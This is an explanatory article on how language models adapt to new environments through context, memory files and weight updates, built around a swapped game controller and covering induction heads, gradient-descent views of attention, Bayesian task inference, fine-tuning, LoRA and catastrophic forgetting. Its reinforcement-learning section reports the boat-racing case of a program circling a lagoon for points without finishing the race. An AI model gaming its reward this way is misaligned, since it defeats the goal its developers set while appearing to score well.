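# Can language models adjust to radically new environments? Learning in context, in weights and in brains

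## What does it mean for a language model to adapt?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it by running it on a very large body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Most people use the model only after training has ended, when these numbers normally stay fixed. Yet users give models plenty of material that was not in the training data, such as last week's news or the rules of a newly invented game, and the models can often work with it. A model can adapt either through new information in the text it is processing or through further training, which changes its internal numbers.

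### What stays fixed when someone types a prompt

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units in which a language model takes in and produces text. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the company's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the model passes these lists through many layers. Each layer combines them with the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion weights. The intermediate results are called activations, and they last only as long as the processing does. The final layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

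The model computes p(next token | context; θ), where θ is all the weights and the context is all the text available to the model at that moment. A prompt changes the context, and therefore the activations, but not θ. One set of weights can therefore serve thousands of people at once, and nothing one person types reaches the others through the weights.

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at one time. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models keep learning after their first training, describes windows of a million tokens or more. But models recall material from the window less accurately as it fills up, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

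The context window also doesn't persist between turns. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude's programming interface keeps no record of earlier turns, so the software around the model, which engineers call the harness, has to send the entire history again with each new user message. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the model processes it again each time. The harness also controls what input the model receives, what gets stored and which tools the model can use.

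Weights change only through training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. The simplest form of the rule is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the prediction error, ∇L is how fast that error grows as each weight increases, and η is the step size. Fine-tuning continues this process on narrower material, such as good answers to questions, or with rewards for outputs that people ranked highly. Any such change to the weights is a weight update, whether it comes from one step or a full training run.

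Until 2020, fine-tuning was the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task, and it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the examples into the prompt instead. They wrote out some 10 to 100 solved cases, added an unsolved one and let the model continue the text without updating its weights. They called the effect "in-context learning", the term still in use. The examples can affect the model's output only by altering the activations from which it computes later tokens. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns the task from scratch or recognises it from its training data.

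### A controller with the wrong buttons

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a browser game in which a figure climbs platforms, fetches a key and opens a door. In one version they reversed the arrow keys, so that "left" moved the figure right and "down" made it jump. The 120 people who played this version took close to 3 minutes on average to finish. Another 120 with ordinary keys took 1.8 minutes, and their figure died less often.

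Now suppose a language model is the player. The harness sends it a description of the screen, the model outputs the name of a button, and the harness presses it. Someone has remapped the controller without notice. The model outputs "left", and in the next description, the figure is further to the right.

After the first surprising press, the evidence is in the context and can affect the model's next output, although this one result has to outweigh a great deal of pretraining text in which left means left. One press is also not enough to show what has changed. The left and right buttons may have been swapped, all the buttons may have been rearranged, the picture may be a mirror image, or a wind may be blowing. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) divides an agent's work in such a situation into monitoring (noticing that an observation contradicts an expectation),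 diagnosis (proposing causes and choosing among them) and repair (correcting only the faulty piece of knowledge). A language model can do all of this within its context window by trying a few more presses and reasoning about the results, and after ten moves it may be playing without mistakes.

When the user then starts a new conversation, the model again outputs "left" when the figure has to go left, as it did on its first move. Saying that it forgot the swap would be slightly misleading, because the swap was never stored in the weights, only in the transcript, which is now gone.

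A harness can prevent that loss by keeping notes. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets Claude create, reread and edit files that outlast the conversation. If one of these files contains the line "left and right are swapped", the model doesn't have to rediscover the swap in the next session, provided that the line is correct and the harness puts it back into the context window. How useful the notes are also depends on what the model chose to write. Anthropic compared the notes of two Claude models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. The older model had copied down what the characters said and had filled 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars. The newer one had 10 files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. Compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary so that work can continue, carries a milder form of the same risk,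 because the summary may omit the swap.

The remaining option is to train the model. Developers record many games played with the remapped controller and update the weights on them until the model presses the right buttons. The model can then use what it learned even with an empty context window and no file. But the update affects everyone who uses the new weights, including people whose controllers work normally, and if somebody repairs the original controller, the model's trained habit will make it press the wrong buttons. Correcting that habit takes fresh evidence in the context or another round of training. The updates may also have disturbed abilities unrelated to the game.

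Hou and colleagues describe the context window, external memory and the weights as layers, and the controller fits their account well. Writing to the window takes almost no resources, and anyone can read what is there, but it is the most volatile of the three. Writing to the weights takes the most resources and gives the steadiest recall. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a fact stored in the weights, such as a user's birthday, is hard to find or delete. Both are easy with a file, so most working agents keep what they gather in files or databases. *Memento-Skills* (2026) reports that most agents run on frozen models, whose weights do not change during use, because constant updating is expensive and complicated. With fixed weights, an agent can adapt only through its input.

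When a model keeps notes, its weights stay the same, but the system of model, harness and files behaves differently. Whether that counts as the model adapting is partly a matter of definition, but the definition matters when people compare results, since one test may examine a model alone and another a model with a well-kept notebook. Weights can also change while a model is in use. In test-time training, software updates some of the weights on the task at hand. A model that plays the game this way could have learned the swapped buttons in its weights by the end of the first game.

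### Grades of novelty

A remapped controller is a fairly mild form of novelty. *NovGrid* (2022) defines the environment as everything except the agent's own decision-making, so novelty can appear almost anywhere, including in the objects, the other players or what a button does. *NovPhy* (2023) adopts the definition used by SAIL-ON, a programme on novelty run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Under this definition, a situation is novel if it violates the stated or unstated assumptions in the agent's model of the world, which makes novelty relative to the agent. The programme's working group later listed eight levels at which this can happen, including objects, actions, interactions and goals. For language models, a coarser scale is enough, based on how much of what people have written stops being a useful guide.

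1. New facts in a familiar domain. The game has a level that the model has never encountered, or a country has a new prime minister. All the old concepts still apply.
2. New rules for familiar objects. The remapped controller belongs here, and so does a ladder that Dubey's team built for another version of their game, which looked ordinary but could be climbed only by pressing "up" and then "left" and "right" in alternation.
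3. New objects or concepts. The world contains things that fit no existing category, or regularities that cannot be stated without inventing a term for them.
4. New senses or means of action. The input comes from a sense for which the player has no vocabulary, or the buttons control some quantity that no person has ever controlled.

Environments toward the far end of this scale are radically new. A change in natural law, one of the possible transformations Langley includes, may begin as a new rule for familiar objects but eventually require new concepts. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, a paper on systems that must cope with such shifts, describes "structurally unexpected" change.

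The scale does not measure difficulty. Agents may recover more easily from new kinds of object than from new kinds of process, but Langley treats this as a hypothesis to test, and *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) also leaves it to future research to determine which novelties are hard. Results from human players suggest that difficulty is hard to guess. Reversing the keys slowed Dubey's players by about a minute. When the team left the rules and keys alone but redrew the screen so that nothing was recognisable as an object, a platform or a ladder, the average time rose to 20 minutes.

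Non-human settings, meaning those for which human writing gives little guidance, are at the far end of the scale. Readings from an instrument that nobody has ever described would be one example. A newly invented game usually would not, even if it is designed to be unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The games come without instructions and use no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Their designers also tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. But the games do rely on knowing that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals, which psychologists call core knowledge. Each game also had to pass a trial with human players, which excluded any that people could not work out in about 20 minutes. This filter makes the comparison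 between people and machines fair, as intended, but it also keeps the games within reach of human intuition, much of which people have written down.

Intuition of this kind can mislead as well as help. Dubey's team gave 30 people a simple game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in the empty space. The players went straight for the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A model trained on human writing may well inherit such assumptions. It also inherits general advice, such as to change one thing at a time and write down what happens, which remains useful in environments that no one has described.

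### Performance, speed and retention

Suppose that two models both end up playing the remapped game without mistakes. One pressed the correct buttons from the first move because its training data included this controller, while the other made mistakes for ten moves before it learned the controls. Their final play looks the same, but only the second has shown any ability to adjust. This distinction is central to Chollet's (2019) argument about how to test machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a given task, so skill alone is little evidence of how the system will handle the next one. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account the knowledge and experience it started with.

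One way to see that efficiency is to plot performance against time and mark when the environment changed. Langley calls this a novelty response curve. It should drop at the mark and climb back as the agent adjusts. The size of the drop depends on how useful the old knowledge still is, and the steepness of the climb shows how fast the agent learns. *ARC-AGI-3* uses a single measure, action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a player needs in an environment it has never seen with a human baseline. The measure does not count reasoning between moves, so a model may deliberate at length without penalty.

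Neither measure shows what remains afterwards. Psychologists have long treated this as a separate question, and *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews the reasons. It uses "performance" for what can be observed during practice or just after it, and "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in other situations. Either can improve without the other. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the goal, and the rats seemed to make little progress. When food was added on the eleventh day, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food there all along, because they had been learning the maze without showing it. In people, cramming often produces quick gains in practice that do not last.

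By this definition, much of what is called in-context learning is performance. The model that had mastered the controller by its tenth move keeps nothing once the transcript is gone. But a frozen model does not forget with time. If the same transcript is restored to the same weights a year later, the model computes the same probabilities. It loses information when someone erases the context, when a summary leaves something out, or when the developer replaces the weights with a retrained version. A claim that a model retained something therefore means little unless the tester says which of these happened between the lesson and the test, and whether the model could still read a file of notes.

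## How does a model learn from its context without changing its weights?

A model with frozen weights may be pressing the right buttons by its tenth move with the remapped controller. Pretraining must already have set those weights so that they turn a record of earlier presses into better predictions. Researchers have described this process as copying, as gradient descent in the activations, and as choosing among tasks encountered in pretraining. These descriptions overlap, and one model may fit all of them to some degree.

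Copying and gradient descent both depend on attention, which moves information from one token to another in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds up their values, counting closer matches more. The trained weights fix how the head computes these lists, but the text in the context determines which tokens match.

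### Copying what came next

Suppose the harness logs each press followed by the resulting movement, so that the first surprise appears as "left right". When the model next outputs "left", an attention head called an induction head makes "right" more probable as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how this head works with another in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information about each token into the activations of the token after it, so the activations at "right" record that "left" came before. When "left" appears again, the induction head computes a query that matches this record, reads the value at "right" and raises the probability of "right". The general pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, as long as the later text repeats the earlier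 text.

Olsson's team measured in-context learning by comparing a model's prediction error at the 50th token of a text with its error at the 500th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a nat is a logarithmic unit of probability). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 nats, which means the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with a single layer, which cannot feed one head's output into another, did not form induction heads and gained little in-context learning ability. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the preceding token, one-layer models improved too.

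In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model predicted the end of "Dursleys" better after the jump, because the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

When Olsson's team switched off the induction heads in small models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. The team did not run this test on its largest models. In those, induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, but a more general ability to chain layers could have produced both. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, which had to predict synthetic token sequences. Without induction heads, the two smaller models fell to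 chance, and the largest got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. These models are still small, and the task of predicting repetitive sequences is close to the behaviour that defines an induction head.

Literal copying also doesn't fully solve the controller problem. A player who has seen "left" move the figure right should suspect that "right" will move it left, but there is no earlier case of "right" to copy from. Olsson and colleagues propose that some heads match tokens that are similar but not identical, and they found heads that did this, for instance when translating. But to extend a numerical pattern to a new input, a model has to fit some kind of rule.

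### Gradient descent in the activations

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = 2x, so the input 3 should give the output 6. An ordinary learning program could fit y = wx by starting from w = 0 and using gradient descent to reduce the summed squared error L(w) = ½Σ(wx − y)². The slope of this error is Σ(wx − y)x, which at w = 0 is −(2×1) − (4×2) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives w = 0 − 0.1×(−10) = 1.0, so the program predicts 3.0 for the input 3.

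The same prediction can be computed without ever writing down w:

prediction = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x_query) = 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.0

Here the 3 and the 6 are the products of each example's input with the query. This is exactly what an attention head computes if the example inputs are its keys, the example outputs are its values and the new input is its query, provided that the head uses the raw products as its attention weights. Researchers call this simplified version linear attention. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that the weights of one such layer can be set so that its output equals one gradient step. (They average the error over the examples, which only rescales the step size.)

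A second layer can take a second step once the first has updated the data. The first step accounted for 1 of the output 2 and for 2 of the output 4, so the first layer replaces those outputs in the activations with the remainders, 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 to the prediction, making it 4.5. Gradient descent gives the same prediction, since its second step moves w to 1.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 6.

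The identity is exact only under conditions that language models don't meet. Each example must arrive as one token that holds both input and output, and the head must leave out softmax, the function standard attention uses to turn match scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. With softmax, a head given these keys and values returns a weighted average of 2 and 4, which is about 3.9 for scores of 3 and 6. No scores could raise this average above 4, so reaching 6 would require other parts of the network.

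Training does find such a solution in a simple setting. Von Oswald's team trained a single linear-attention layer on random linear problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its predictions on 10,000 new problems closely matched those of one gradient step, and after a correction for scale, its weights matched the ones in the proof. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also adjusts the input data at each step. The match was looser with softmax and the other usual components. When inputs and outputs came as separate tokens, as they do in text, a two-layer network first copied each output next to its input and then took one gradient step, so copying and gradient descent may well work together. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of what happens in real models.

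Later results make the literal version harder to defend. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the distribution of prompts changed. A true least-squares algorithm would not have failed. The transformers' behaviour followed statistical features of the training data, which suggests memorisation. But a fixed number of gradient steps can fail in the same way. If the two examples above were (10, 20) and (20, 40), a step size of 0.1 would send w to 100, when the correct value is 2. In von Oswald's tests, a gradient step tuned to inputs between −1 and 1 also went wrong on larger inputs, as did the trained layer. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against exact least squares than against gradient descent.

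The formula also gives old and new examples equal weight, which is a weakness when the player's world keeps changing. If the rule changes to y = −2x and the context gains (1, −2) and (2, −4), the four terms cancel and the prediction is 0. Qin (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied rules that drift within one context. Gated linear attention, which can learn to discount older inputs, had lower errors on these rules than plain linear attention.

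### Context as a temporary change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found that context can have the same effect in a transformer as a change to its weights, even without linear attention or a particular form of prompt. The output of each attention layer goes to a small feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a matrix of weights. Suppose that matrix is a single weight of 2, and the attention layer outputs 1 for some token without context and 1.5 with it. With the context, the multiplication gives 3. Without the context, it would also give 3 if the weight were 3 instead of 2. In that sense, the context has the same effect as raising the weight by 1.

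For full matrices, the equivalent change is ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖², where a is what the attention layer passes on without the context and δ is what the context adds to it. This is a rank-1 matrix, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers. Dherin's team tested a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, first with the context and then with altered weights instead. The outputs agreed to within about 0.000001.

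The model's stored weights never actually change, and the equivalent change is different for each token. If the context moved another token's value from 1 to 1.25, the equivalent weight would be 2.5. A long prompt therefore does not correspond to one new set of weights that a developer could save. However, Dherin and colleagues approximated one in a single-layer model by fitting one fixed change to as many as 100 queries. The more queries they used, the better the change worked on other queries.

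This result doesn't show that the changes are useful, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, which can't make good use of examples. Dherin and colleagues also express the sequence of changes as gradient descent, but they point out that any sequence of additions can be written that way. Their comparison with real training is more informative. In a transformer pretrained on regression problems, the implicit changes were in similar directions to actual weight updates on the same examples and reduced the error about as much. So pretraining can produce a model whose computation changes usefully in response to context, at least on these problems.

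### Choosing among known tasks

Another way to explain in-context learning is to set aside the model's layers and ask what a good predictor of text would have to do. The opening of a document is evidence about what kind of document it is, which helps to predict the rest. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Biographies usually go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that has inferred this pattern will continue with "Polish", even though no biography lists three people like this.

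In their account, a hidden concept generates each document, and the model weighs the concepts by how well they fit the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, p(concept | prompt) is proportional to the concept's prior probability (how common it was in pretraining) times the probability that the concept would produce this prompt. Xie's team proved that, with enough examples, the correct concept becomes the most probable even though prompts look different from pretraining documents, as long as each example provides more information about the concept than is lost to the unfamiliar format. The proof assumes that the model's family of concepts includes the correct one and that every concept in the family has a nonzero prior probability.

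The controller example shows why the assumption matters. A reasoner might consider only three explanations for what the "left" button does and give the true one, that the buttons are swapped, a prior probability of zero. It might then press "left" ten times and see the figure move right every time.

| What "left" does | Chance of moving right | Before any press | After 1 press | After 10 presses |
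|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally, with rare slips | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | below 0.000001 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 | above 0.999999 |
| Is swapped, with rare slips | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoner ends up almost certain that the button is random, and gives the next press a 50 per cent chance of moving the figure right. A million more presses would not help, because the swapped rule started with a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A very small prior would only have delayed learning. If the swapped rule had started at 0.001, it would have reached about 78 per cent after ten presses and more than 99.9 per cent after twenty.

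Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) used a related mathematical framework in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it. This bears on the question Brown and colleagues left open in 2020. But both proofs assume that pretraining data are a mixture of hidden tasks, and proving that in-context learning works for tasks in the mixture does not show that it fails for tasks outside it. Real networks also don't store a list of rules with a probability for each.

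Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained GPT-2-type networks from scratch on one family of functions (linear, quadratic or a small neural network) and then showed them examples from another. A network trained on linear functions fitted quadratic examples about as well as the best linear function would. Its error even spiked when the number of examples equalled the number of inputs, here 20, as it does in linear regression. With more examples, the network found a better fit within the family it was trained on, but it did not learn to fit functions outside that family.

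### New rules from known parts

The zero-prior argument is strict, but how much it rules out depends on what the candidates are. If a model could use only complete rules it had met in pretraining, almost anything new would be out of reach. But if it has ten basic operations and can apply any five in a row, it can form 100,000 rules, most of which need not have appeared in any document. If every operation is equally likely at each step, each rule has a prior probability of 0.00001, which evidence can overcome. The swapped controller is an easy case because it combines the normal controls with a reversal. Such a model still can't learn rules that need an operation it lacks or more steps than it can chain together.

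Wang's team found that a model can do a new task from its context by combining steps it already knows. For example, language models can sort reviews into "foo" and "bar" when the examples use these words in place of "positive" and "negative", although few training texts can have contained that task. A model can do this by working out which examples resemble the new review and then copying their label. In an artificial version, the researchers trained networks to estimate a linear function and retrieve the label attached to its value. The more labels a network was trained on, the better it handled new ones. But the networks had learned to attach new labels to a kind of rule they already knew, so the extra labels gave no advantage when the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, even though the correct label was usually in the context to copy.

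A model may have the parts it needs for a task and still fail to combine them. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, an open model of 2024 with 8 billion weights, examples in which the correct answer appeared with its letters reversed, as in "evitisop" for "positive". The model tended to reverse the word in the question instead of finding the answer and reversing that. In another test it had to learn a random mapping from word vectors to ten labels. With up to 1,000 examples, its accuracy stayed close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, although it did much better when it could retrieve a repeated pair. These scores are now out of date, and in both tests the model had to answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps. Writing out the steps puts each result into the context, where the next step can use it, so a model can chain more operations than it could in a single pass through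 its layers.

### What the training data must contain

A language model learns induction heads or gradient steps, if it learns them at all, because they reduce prediction error on the training data. How much they help depends on the data. Chan (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning emerges more readily when the data are bursty, meaning that an item appears many times close together and then not for a long while. Having many rare items also helps, as does having items whose meaning changes with context.

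Ordinary text has all of these. The name of a minor character may occur fifty times in one novel and nowhere else, so storing facts about it in the weights is of little use, but using its earlier appearances improves later predictions. Storage in the weights is useful for common words with stable meanings. In Chan's experiments, the two kinds of learning could coexist in one model when the data followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and many are rare, as words are.

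Chan found that such data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. But Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in both kinds of network when they trained them on their own artificial documents. The architecture evidently matters, but how much depends on the task.

Longer training contexts can help or hinder in-context learning. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), they slow the formation of induction heads, and burstiness may help because it brings related items closer together. But *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, 2026) identifies long contexts and diverse environments as the main requirements for models that learn to predict how an environment will respond. Induction heads are easier to learn from short contexts, but a short context may not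 contain enough evidence to work out an unfamiliar maze.

Adding more unusual material to the training data also has a drawback. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) analyses training data with heavier tails, meaning a larger share of rare and extreme tasks. Such data make it easier for a model to select the right task from the context, especially when test conditions differ from training, but the model generalises less well from them if the total amount of data is limited.

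The ability can also fade. Once the weights hold the answers to the training questions, using the context no longer reduces the error, so further training stops reinforcing the circuits that use it. *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, by Ku, Griffiths and Chan, compares this with evolution, which can build a response into the genes when an environment stays the same for generations. Models likewise tend to learn in the weights when tasks are stable, and in context when tasks change and the context gives reliable clues. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) found that models trained on a single task, an extreme case of stability, largely ignored their context.

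*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) contains an example of the conflict. A model is told that Cxx1h, an invented person, lives in Kjheergg, an invented city, and is then asked where Cxx1h lives. A base model answers "Kjheergg" with near certainty. A version fine-tuned on facts about invented people gives that answer a probability of only about 16 per cent, and gives another city, Kxxh, about 64 per cent. For some other names, the fine-tuned version still follows the prompt. A model trained for a long time on one controller could fail in the same way, even when its context shows that the controller has been swapped.

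In-context learning can persist throughout broad pretraining. In Olsson's language models, the measured benefit of context stayed at about 0.4 nats until training ended, perhaps because varied text keeps introducing names and situations that the weights have not stored.

### Does this count as learning?

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses a definition from learning theory, under which a system has learned a task if its error on new cases stays below some bound, whatever distribution they come from. This definition doesn't require the weights to change, so in-context learning qualifies in principle. To test it in practice, de Wynter gave nine tasks to four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5. The tasks included checking whether a string contains an even number of zeros and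 whether a list of moves leads through a maze, and their data contained few or no natural words. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with between 0 and 100 examples in the prompt. Five per cent of the test answers were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task would score at most 95 per cent.

Accuracy rose with more examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100, many more than the handful in a typical prompt. With that many examples, the wording of the instructions hardly mattered, and even random words worked almost as well as sensible instructions. The models were then getting most of their information from the examples, which is some evidence against the view that examples only help a model identify a task it has already learned.

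But performance was uneven. The best average score was 94 per cent for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 63 per cent for checking a path through a maze, although a very simple kind of machine can solve both. Accuracy at computing the final balance of a vending machine reached 16 per cent and barely improved with more examples. Accuracy also fell as the distribution of test cases moved further from that of the examples. Chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out its steps, gave the best results on several tasks but also the steepest decline. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

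That standard is hard to meet. Learning theory usually tests a learner on the distribution it trained on, and in de Wynter's experiments conventional methods such as decision trees also got worse when the distribution shifted, on every task except the one about zeros. Those methods beat the average in-context result on half the tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100. The study left out reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer. De Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks but remain inconsistent across similar ones and sensitive to shifts.

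A model can also learn the wrong rule when its context supports two. Suppose that in every example, a door that opens is both red and marked with a star. If only the star matters, a player who goes by colour will do well until a blue door with a star appears. *In-Context Adaptation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines this type of problem by giving a model a few demonstrations from a new environment and testing whether it applies what it already knows in a way that fits. The benchmark comes from invariant learning, which looks for relationships that stay the same across environments while others change. Transformers trained to predict the next token tended to rely on the accidental relationships and reasoned poorly once these no longer held. *In-Context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* had found the same weakness in models trained specifically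 to learn classification tasks from context.

Both studies also report ways to reduce the problem. *In-Context Adaptation* rebuilds the context before the model answers, a method it calls Adaptive Context Engineering, and reports significant gains under shifted conditions. The work on spurious correlations instead trains the model on examples constructed so that the misleading relationship fails within the context itself, which gives the model practice at telling the two rules apart.

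Other shifts do much less damage. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) examined models pretrained on tasks of varying difficulty and then tested on a different mix of them. Errors stayed close to those without the shift, and a mathematical analysis gives guarantees for certain shifts of this kind. The Bayesian account predicts this, because changing how often known tasks occur leaves the right one with a prior above zero, so a few examples can still make it the most probable. The red-door case is harder because both rules fit every example, and more examples of the same kind would not show which is right. A player who can act could find out by trying a blue door.

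## What can weight updates add, and what do they damage?

A model that learns something by trying a blue door keeps it only while the record of the attempt stays in its context. For the model to open starred doors of any colour from an empty context, its weights have to change. Training can also supply things that context cannot, such as an operation the model lacks. But other tasks use the same weights, and the model may get worse at them.

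### What one step does

In the update rule θ ← θ − η∇L, the error L for a language model is usually −log p(correct token), so the error is large when the model considered the correct token unlikely. Suppose the model must predict which way the figure moves after "left" on the remapped controller. It gives "left" a probability of 90 per cent and "right", the correct answer, 10 per cent. It computes these probabilities from a score for each word. The slope of the error with respect to each score is the word's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the other. With a step size η of 1, the score for "right" rises by 0.9 and the score for "left" falls by the same amount. The probability of "right" is now 40 per cent, and a second step takes it to 69 per cent. The steps shrink as the prediction improves, and when the model already predicts the correct token with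 near certainty, the scores barely change.

A real model computes its scores from billions of weights instead of storing two for this one case. An algorithm called backpropagation therefore works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and the step changes all of them a little. The same weights help predict what follows "left" in a driving lesson or an election report, so those predictions shift too. The rule accounts for those shifts only if the training examples include such texts.

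### Demonstrations, rewards and adapters

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in examples of the right output, so it can teach a model to produce something it would never have produced by itself. But those examples must come from a person or another program that can already do the task.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts. The model makes several attempts, a program gives each a reward R, and the weights change by η(R − b)∇log p(attempt), where η is the learning rate and b is the average reward. Attempts that score above average become more probable and the others less. If every attempt fails, R − b is zero for each and the weights don't change. A model that finds the right sequence of buttons once in 10,000 games has to play 10,000 games, on average, before it gets any useful signal. In a radically new environment, this can be as serious an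 obstacle as a very small prior is for in-context learning.

Low-rank adapters limit which weights change, and they can be trained with either signal. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues froze each original weight matrix W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, whereas undoing a full update requires a saved copy of the old weights.

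All of these methods require someone to decide what the model trains on and when. An engineer who updates the weights after one surprising press may teach the model that the buttons are swapped when in fact a wind was blowing. If the engineer waits for more evidence, the model keeps making mistakes. Supervised training on recordings of early games teaches the model to copy the wrong presses as readily as the right ones.

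Training can also go wrong when the reward doesn't match the intended goal. Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, described a program trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles there. It scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players but never finished the race.

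### Forgetting with one weight, and with two

The program y = wx, trained on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), ends up with w = 2. Suppose it is then trained on y = −x, with the examples (1, −1) and (2, −2). The slope of the error is now 5(w + 1), so with a step size of 0.1, each step halves the distance between w and −1. The weight goes from 2 to 0.5, then to −0.25 and −0.625, and after ten steps it is about −0.997. For the input 3, the program now outputs −2.99 instead of 6. It has completely lost the first function, because w can hold only one value and the new one replaced the old. This is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 in a network that learned to add one to a number, then lost most of that ability while learning to add two.

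One weight cannot hold both rules, but even a larger network with room for both can lose the first while learning the second. Suppose the program has a second weight, v, and also receives a number c, which is 0 in the first game and 1 in the second. It computes y = (w + vc)x, so w = 2 and v = −3 would get both games right. But if it starts from w = 2 and v = 0 and trains on the second game alone, every step changes w and v by the same amount, since both contribute equally to the error. Training ends at w = 0.5 and v = −1.5. The program now gets the second game right but the first wrong, because in the first game it multiplies x by 0.5 instead of 2.

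Replay means mixing old examples into the new training data. With examples from both games, the only values that fit are w = 2 and v = −3, and gradient descent finds them. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tried this at scale in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They continued training a model pretrained on English with German text, took a quarter of the new training mix from the old data, and adjusted the schedule of step sizes. The result roughly matched a model trained from scratch on all the data. But replay requires the old data, and most developers don't publish theirs, so people adapting a downloaded model usually have to find a substitute.

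Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights. If the penalty pulls w back towards 2, v has to change instead and ends at −3. It is hard to know which weights to protect. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), estimates how much each weight matters for the old task and multiplies that weight's penalty by the estimate, so that unimportant weights can move freely. As tasks accumulate, fewer weights remain free to move.

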